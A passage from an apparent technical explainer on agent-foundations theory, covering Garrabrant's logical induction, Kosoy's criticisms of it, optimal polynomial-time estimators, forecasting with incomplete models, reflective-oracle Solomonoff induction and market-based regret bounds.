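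Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The construction relies on traders' orders changing continuously with prices, a condition that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes in its definition of a trader. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees prices at which the traders as a group cannot profit. Logical inductors learn many patterns long before the deductive process can prove the individual cases, and in the limit their beliefs are logically consistent.

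*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes four criticisms of logical induction as a theory of agents:

1. It guarantees good beliefs, but an agent needs guarantees about how well it achieves its goals.
2. Its guarantees are asymptotic and have no useful rates of convergence. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, while an agent should choose which programs to run.
3. It does not aim for feasible computing time.
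4. It does not use what it learns to improve its own learning.

Garrabrant and colleagues largely concede the first three. They write that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, does not make decisions and has poor convergence bounds, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Kosoy also questions why an agent should care about traders that could exploit its beliefs if its environment contains no such traders. One defence of requiring unexploitable beliefs is that this single criterion implies many properties that seem desirable for other reasons. Another is that it allows beliefs to change through thought alone, without prescribing how each change must happen. Kosoy replies that a metacognitive agent's beliefs about the world also change without new observations of the world, because it learns from the outputs of programs. It could run a logical inductor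 in the envelope and learn how far to trust it. Kosoy is fairly confident that metacognitive agents can imitate other reasoners in this way, but acknowledges that relying only on such opaque hypotheses would require a lot of data and computing time.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, developed an alternative that limits computing time from the start. Suppose you see a car with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of ten to one that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one in sixteen numbers of this size is prime. Since this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the chance rises to between a fifth and a quarter, so the bet is a good one. (The number is actually 271 × 28,099.)

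To define such probabilities in general, let f(x) be the correct answer to a question x, where x comes from a distribution D_k and k measures the size of the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time algorithm Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) quickly becomes negligible as k grows. If x is the output of a suitable one-way function and f(x) is a bit of information about the input that no fast algorithm can predict, the constant estimate ½ is optimal.

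Kosoy proved that these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are well calibrated and have a counterpart of conditional probability, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to the estimate that either one occurs. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average.

Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on the problem and on the exact definition. One theorem covers every problem, but it allows the estimator an advice string for each problem size, which can contain the best short program. A more useful theorem covers problems for which a computer can efficiently generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries all short programs on a sample of these questions and uses the one with the smallest error. It runs in polynomial time because program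 length grows only logarithmically, the same restriction that made Vovk's learner feasible.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the answer depends only on k. For any particular k, a program could contain the answer, and an optimal estimator has to do as well as all such programs. It would therefore have to be almost perfect, which is impossible if the problem is hard enough.

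This theory sets a more practical standard than logical induction, but for a narrower range of questions. It assigns a probability to "7614829 is prime" as one of many similar questions, but not to "there are no odd perfect numbers". Like logical induction, it is a theory of beliefs and does not determine which programs an agent should run or how it should act.

### From prediction markets to regret bounds

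Infra-Bayesian theory also uses a version of the market from logical induction. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces mathematical statements with sequences of observations, and traders with gamblers. Each gambler's bets are profitable if a particular incomplete model is true. An incomplete model is essentially a credal set, such as all the distributions in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. As in logical induction, the forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group cannot profit.

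Kosoy proved that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions almost surely converge to every model on the list that is true. For example, if every second bit repeats the previous one, the forecaster eventually becomes confident that this will continue, even if an opponent chooses the other bits. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, and it does not account for computing time.

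*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives error bounds for a similar problem, using a much more powerful predictor. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. In borderline cases it may answer at random, which avoids contradictions. With such an oracle, the predictor can compete with a hypothesis that follows the rule on every second bit and copies the predictor's forecasts on the others. Because the two differ only on the bits that the rule covers, the predictor's total extra surprise on those bits is at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant. If this total is 50 bits, the predictor will give the correct bit a probability of ½ or less at most 50 times, however long the sequence is. No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle,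 so this still does not provide a feasible learner.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds rely on a simulated prediction market, which is a further step in this direction. In the later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports that their generalisation of decision-estimation coefficients has important connections to logical induction (which Kosoy calls Garrabrant induction) and begins to unify the two approaches. The published theorems support part of this claim. The algorithm uses a market to make decisions and has explicit regret bounds for any number of rounds, which answers the first criticism of logical induction and much of the second. But it is still too slow for large hypothesis classes, and its hypotheses are about observations of the world rather than the outputs of programs.
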